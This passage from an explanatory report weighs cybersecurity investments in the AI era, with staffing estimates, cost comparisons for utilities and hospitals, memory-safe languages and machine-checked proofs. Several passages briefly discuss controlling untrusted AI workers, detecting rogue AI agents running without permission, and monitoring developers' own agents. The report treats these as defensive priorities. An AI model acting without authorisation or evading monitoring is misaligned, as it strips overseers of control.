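Chaver, whose shortlist of security problems came up earlier as a way to reduce the danger from AI itself, estimated how many people work on each kind of security that AI makes more important. She wrote after her employer took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and Chaver's post was online by mid-February 2026, before Mythos Preview. She listed the organisations involved and guessed how many people at each contribute to relevant projects:

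| Work | Estimated contributors |
|---|---|
| Securing critical infrastructure | 150–200 |
| Securing code that AI writes | 120–150 |
| Securing AI infrastructure | about 120 |

AI infrastructure here means AI models and the computers that train and run them. Within that last row, Chaver counts only 5 to 15 people working on safe ways to use AI workers that nobody fully trusts, and 1 to 5 on detecting and stopping AI systems that run without permission.

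Chaver thinks that the 120 people in the last row do about as much work as 40 to 60 full-time workers. Her figures for the other fields count everyone who contributes, however little, so the 150–200 people in critical infrastructure are comparable to the 120. Critical infrastructure therefore has between 1.25 and 1.7 times as many people. Comparing it with the full-time figure would make it look three or four times as large.

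That is a modest difference, but Chaver has other reasons for advising people to choose AI infrastructure. She thinks critical infrastructure already has more money and public attention, and expected it to get still more from the US government and OpenAI. She also doubts that anyone outside the AI safety community will work on controlling rogue AI. She calls her investigation "relatively shallow" and says she probably missed private research.

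The more serious problem is that she counts research and engineering projects on critical infrastructure, such as rewriting old code in a safer programming language, but not the people who install the results. ISC2, a professional association, estimated in 2024 that about 5.5 million people work in cybersecurity worldwide. Hardly any of them work for small water systems. Even with plenty of researchers, critical infrastructure could have almost nobody to do basic tasks such as changing a pump controller's password.

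Governments have also started paying more attention to the area Chaver favours. In late January, the UK government asked for information on how to protect models from theft and systems from autonomous agents (*Secure AI infrastructure*, 2026). In August, the US standards agency NIST released a draft analysis of the threats to AI data centres and the gaps in their protection, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). This work is preliminary, but more people are probably working on these problems now than when Chaver counted them. The break-in at Hugging Face, which also happened after her survey, showed how much work on rogue agents remained.

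In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) instead emphasise resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They want a broad set of defences against AI risks and call resilience "the most neglected component today". They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for defences that still work when attackers have such models. AISI's finding that a free Chinese model caught up with Mythos 5 in about five months supports that expectation.

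Kapoor and colleagues made this argument while announcing a new research organisation to study resilience, and they give no figures for people or money to support the word "most". Their claim is also broader than Chaver's, because she compares specialist security projects and they compare making AI models behave well with everything else society could do. AI developers could be short of people to guard models at the same time as towns are short of people who can run a pump by hand.

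The advice still conflicts for someone who can fund only one option, and much of the disagreement depends on the lag between closed and open-weight models. If an equally good open-weight model arrives within months, preventing the theft of today's best model gains only those months, while a town's ability to run its pumps by hand remains useful. But this reasoning applies only to theft. Monitoring a developer's own agents, the item on Chaver's list with the fewest people working on it, is useful however quickly open-weight models improve, because those agents have access to the developer's computers that an outsider's copy of a model lacks.

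### Comparing the measures

A choice between fields still leaves open what to buy. These are five measures that money or staff could expand:

| Measure | Time before it helps | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on help for small operators | Days to weeks | Skilled people's time | New weaknesses after the helpers leave |
| Safer programming languages | Years for most software | Training, and rewriting old code | Mistakes of logic, stolen passwords |
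| Machine-checked proofs | Months, plus time for adoption | Computing and specialists | Anything the proved statement doesn't cover |
| Isolation | Hours to weeks | Convenience and staff time | Insiders and any remaining connection |
| Recovery | Weeks to months | Practice, spare equipment and backups | Stolen data and immediate physical harm |

#### Help for small operators

The cost of helping each utility depends on how many one engineer can visit in a year. Suppose an engineer costs $200,000 a year, including travel, and can help 50 small utilities in that time, at $4,000 each. Visiting all of the roughly 40,000 small American water systems once would take 800 engineers one year and cost $160 million, or about $7 for each of the systems' 23 million customers.

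The EPA's inspector general found serious flaws in 97 large systems, which together serve 26.6 million people. If repairs cost $1 million per system, 250 times as much as a visit to a small one, the total would be $97 million. That is less than $4 per person served, which makes large systems look like a better use of money than small ones.

But large systems can also raise money from many customers, so some would repair the flaws without help. If half would, and a funder can't tell which half, the cost for each additional person protected doubles to about $7, and the advantage disappears. A government could avoid this problem by requiring large systems to pay for their own repairs and keeping its money for small ones.

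These sums use invented prices for the visits and repairs, and they depend on the help working. The Texas pilot, Project Watershed 250, could supply better figures, especially if its organisers return a year later to see whether a contractor has reconnected the controllers to the internet. This kind of help has a great advantage over the more technical measures because it deals with default passwords, the weakness that attackers used in July.

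#### Safer programming languages

In older languages such as C, programmers manage memory by hand, and a small mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite data. Newer languages such as Rust rule out most of these mistakes automatically. PHP is written in C, and both PHP2Shell flaws came from how it handled memory.

The best evidence for memory-safe languages comes from Google, which began writing most new parts of Android in them. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. The number of memory errors fell too, which matters because a falling share alone can mislead, as it did with the Glasswing firms' exploited flaws.

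Google achieved this while leaving most of its old code in place. Its engineers reasoned that old code has fewer flaws left because people have had years to find them, so a software maker gains most by changing how it writes new code. Changing only new code also keeps the measure fairly cheap. But AI may weaken the argument, because attackers can now search old code at little cost, and both Copy Fail and PHP2Shell had survived in old code for about a decade. Rewriting old programs would address this, and AI makes a first draft much cheaper, but somebody still has to check that the new version does everything customers relied on in the old one.

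#### Machine-checked proofs

An ordinary test runs a program on some inputs and looks for a failure. Even a very thorough test covers almost none of the possibilities. An input of 100 characters, each with 256 possible values, can take

$$256^{100} \approx 10^{241}$$

forms, and a machine that tried a million a second would get through about 3 × 10¹³ of them in a year.

Formal verification replaces testing with a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property for every input the proof covers. Someone must first state the property exactly, for example that the program never reads memory outside the area reserved for it. A person or an AI then writes the proof, and a separate program called a proof checker checks each step. Because the checker rejects wrong steps, people can safely accept a proof from an AI that sometimes makes mistakes.

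Formal verification has always been difficult because it takes so much labour. Experts spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are ready-made components that programmers use to build larger programs. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal verification. Claude also found flaws that had gone unnoticed for years, and in some cases it had to repair the code before it could prove anything.

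Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, adds that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that constantly tests open-source software with odd inputs. The proofs average about 1.5 million lines per library. Nobody could read that much, so people have to trust the proof checker and focus on whether Claude proved the statement they need.

Those statements are narrower than "this library is secure". Typically, Claude proved that a test program using the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The test program runs one task at a time and is built for a particular kind of chip. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that use the library in ways the test doesn't. The comparison with seL4 is therefore a little unfair to seL4, whose experts proved that the kernel does what its specification requires, a much stronger result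 than the absence of memory errors.

A program without memory errors can still do harm. For example, a billing website can show one customer another customer's bill without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such mistakes logic bugs and explains that they break rules the developers usually never wrote down. Automated tools rarely detect them because nothing visibly fails. In principle, a proof could rule out the billing mistake, but only after someone wrote the missing rule. Anthropic tried four ways of using AI to look for logic bugs and found that the simplest worked best, so part of this work may not need expensive specialists.

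Formal verification does the most good on small programs that many others depend on. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines, and only with a concrete plan for getting people to adopt the verified version. The plan matters because a proof doesn't protect people who run an older copy, and every later change to the code needs a new proof. The paper recommends adding other measures for larger programs and quicker results.

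Anthropic sells the model that wrote the proofs, but this conflict of interest matters less than it does for most company claims, because anyone with a proof checker can test a published proof. The company's statement that standard defences "are no longer sufficient" deserves more doubt. The summer's water systems lacked a standard defence that they needed, a changed password.

#### Isolation and recovery

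Isolating a machine, for example by disconnecting it from the internet or separating it from the office network, lowers the chance that an attack succeeds. Recovery, which means restoring a service after an attack, reduces the harm from each success. Neither requires knowing which flaw the attacker used. Recovery also helps when a faulty patch causes the failure, so it is more valuable when updates are rushed.

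Manual recovery worked in Braham and Ukraine, but it depended on equipment and skills that an organisation can lose if it automates fully and its experienced staff retire.

Protection and recovery both reduce the expected loss from attacks, so buying one reduces the value of the other. If a hospital has a 2% chance each year of an attack that stops its computers for 20 days, and each day costs $1 million, its expected loss is $400,000 a year.

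| What the hospital buys | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $400,000 |
| Protection that halves the chance of a successful attack | $200,000 |
| Tested backups that shorten the stoppage to 5 days | $100,000 |
| Both | $50,000 |

The protection is worth $200,000 a year to a hospital without backups and $50,000 to one that already has them. A salesperson who quotes $200,000 to every hospital will exaggerate the benefit to those with backups. If AI doubles the number of attacks, every figure in the table doubles, and backups are still the better first purchase.

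The sum leaves out any deaths. It also leaves out stolen data, for which criminals can demand payment even if the hospital is running again the next day.

### From a utility to a funder

A small water utility can usually begin without deciding how dangerous AI is. Its choice might look like this, again with invented figures:

| Purchase | Yearly cost | Expected yearly loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
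| Taking the pump controller off the internet | $2,000 | $12,000 |
| Replacing an unreliable pump | $10,000 | $27,000 |
| A monitoring service, once the controller is offline | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The utility should disconnect the controller first and then buy the pump. Monitoring would then cost ten times what it saves, because disconnecting the controller is cheap and removes most of the danger. A city that can't disconnect its controllers, because one control room runs dozens of sites, could easily find that monitoring is worth the money. Both utilities should also practise running their plants by hand with the staff they would have on a holiday weekend.

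A software maker should check its backlog of known flaws before paying for more scanning. If it finds 100 serious flaws a month and fixes 60, a better scanner mainly lengthens the backlog, and its next hire should be someone who writes or tests fixes. A maker with a short backlog has more to gain from searching harder. Nearly all software makers would benefit from writing new code in a safer language, since that code will have fewer flaws to fix. Mathematical proofs that code is correct are worth considering for small components that many other programs use.

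Governments can do the most good where the people who pay for security aren't the ones who benefit. They could support small utilities, open-source maintainers, and stocks of spare controllers that several towns could draw on in the same week. By this reasoning, the American government's cuts were a mistake, because they removed help from organisations that can't replace it. Governments can also make large operators pay for repairs they can afford, although the EPA's failed attempt suggests that this would require a clearer law.

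AI developers are responsible for securing their own models and monitoring their own agents, because nobody else can. Outsiders can inspect this work or design better methods, but they can't put those methods in place. A developer that also wants to help others should ask them what they need. For example, a maintainer with a thousand unread reports would rather have a colleague for a year than more credits for finding flaws.

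The shortage of people matters to a career choice, as well as the size of the risk. According to Chaver, AI infrastructure most needs mid-career security engineers from AI developers, large cloud companies or national security work. It also needs people who know AI hardware and systems well, can write standards, or can start organisations. One such person working full-time would add about 2% to the effort she estimated. For someone without that background, a hospital or local utility may be a better place to start. A competent generalist can remove a lot of risk there, and will learn how security fails in an organisation with no money for it.

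A charitable funder first has to decide which harm it most wants to prevent. If that is loss of control over AI, Chaver's advice is sound, especially on monitoring agents and stopping unauthorised ones, where five more people could double the number working on the problem. A funder that cares more about ordinary losses and interrupted services should pay for maintainers' time and for hands-on help at small operators. Neither funder should pay large companies to find flaws in their own products, since they will do that anyway.

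Research funders have some guidance on what to support. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025), for example, asked specialists which research into AI reliability and security should come first. Funders of practical help have much less to go on, but they could cheaply learn more. If 200 utilities apply for help and there is money for 100, the funder can choose by lottery and, a year later, compare how many controllers in each group are still reachable from the internet.
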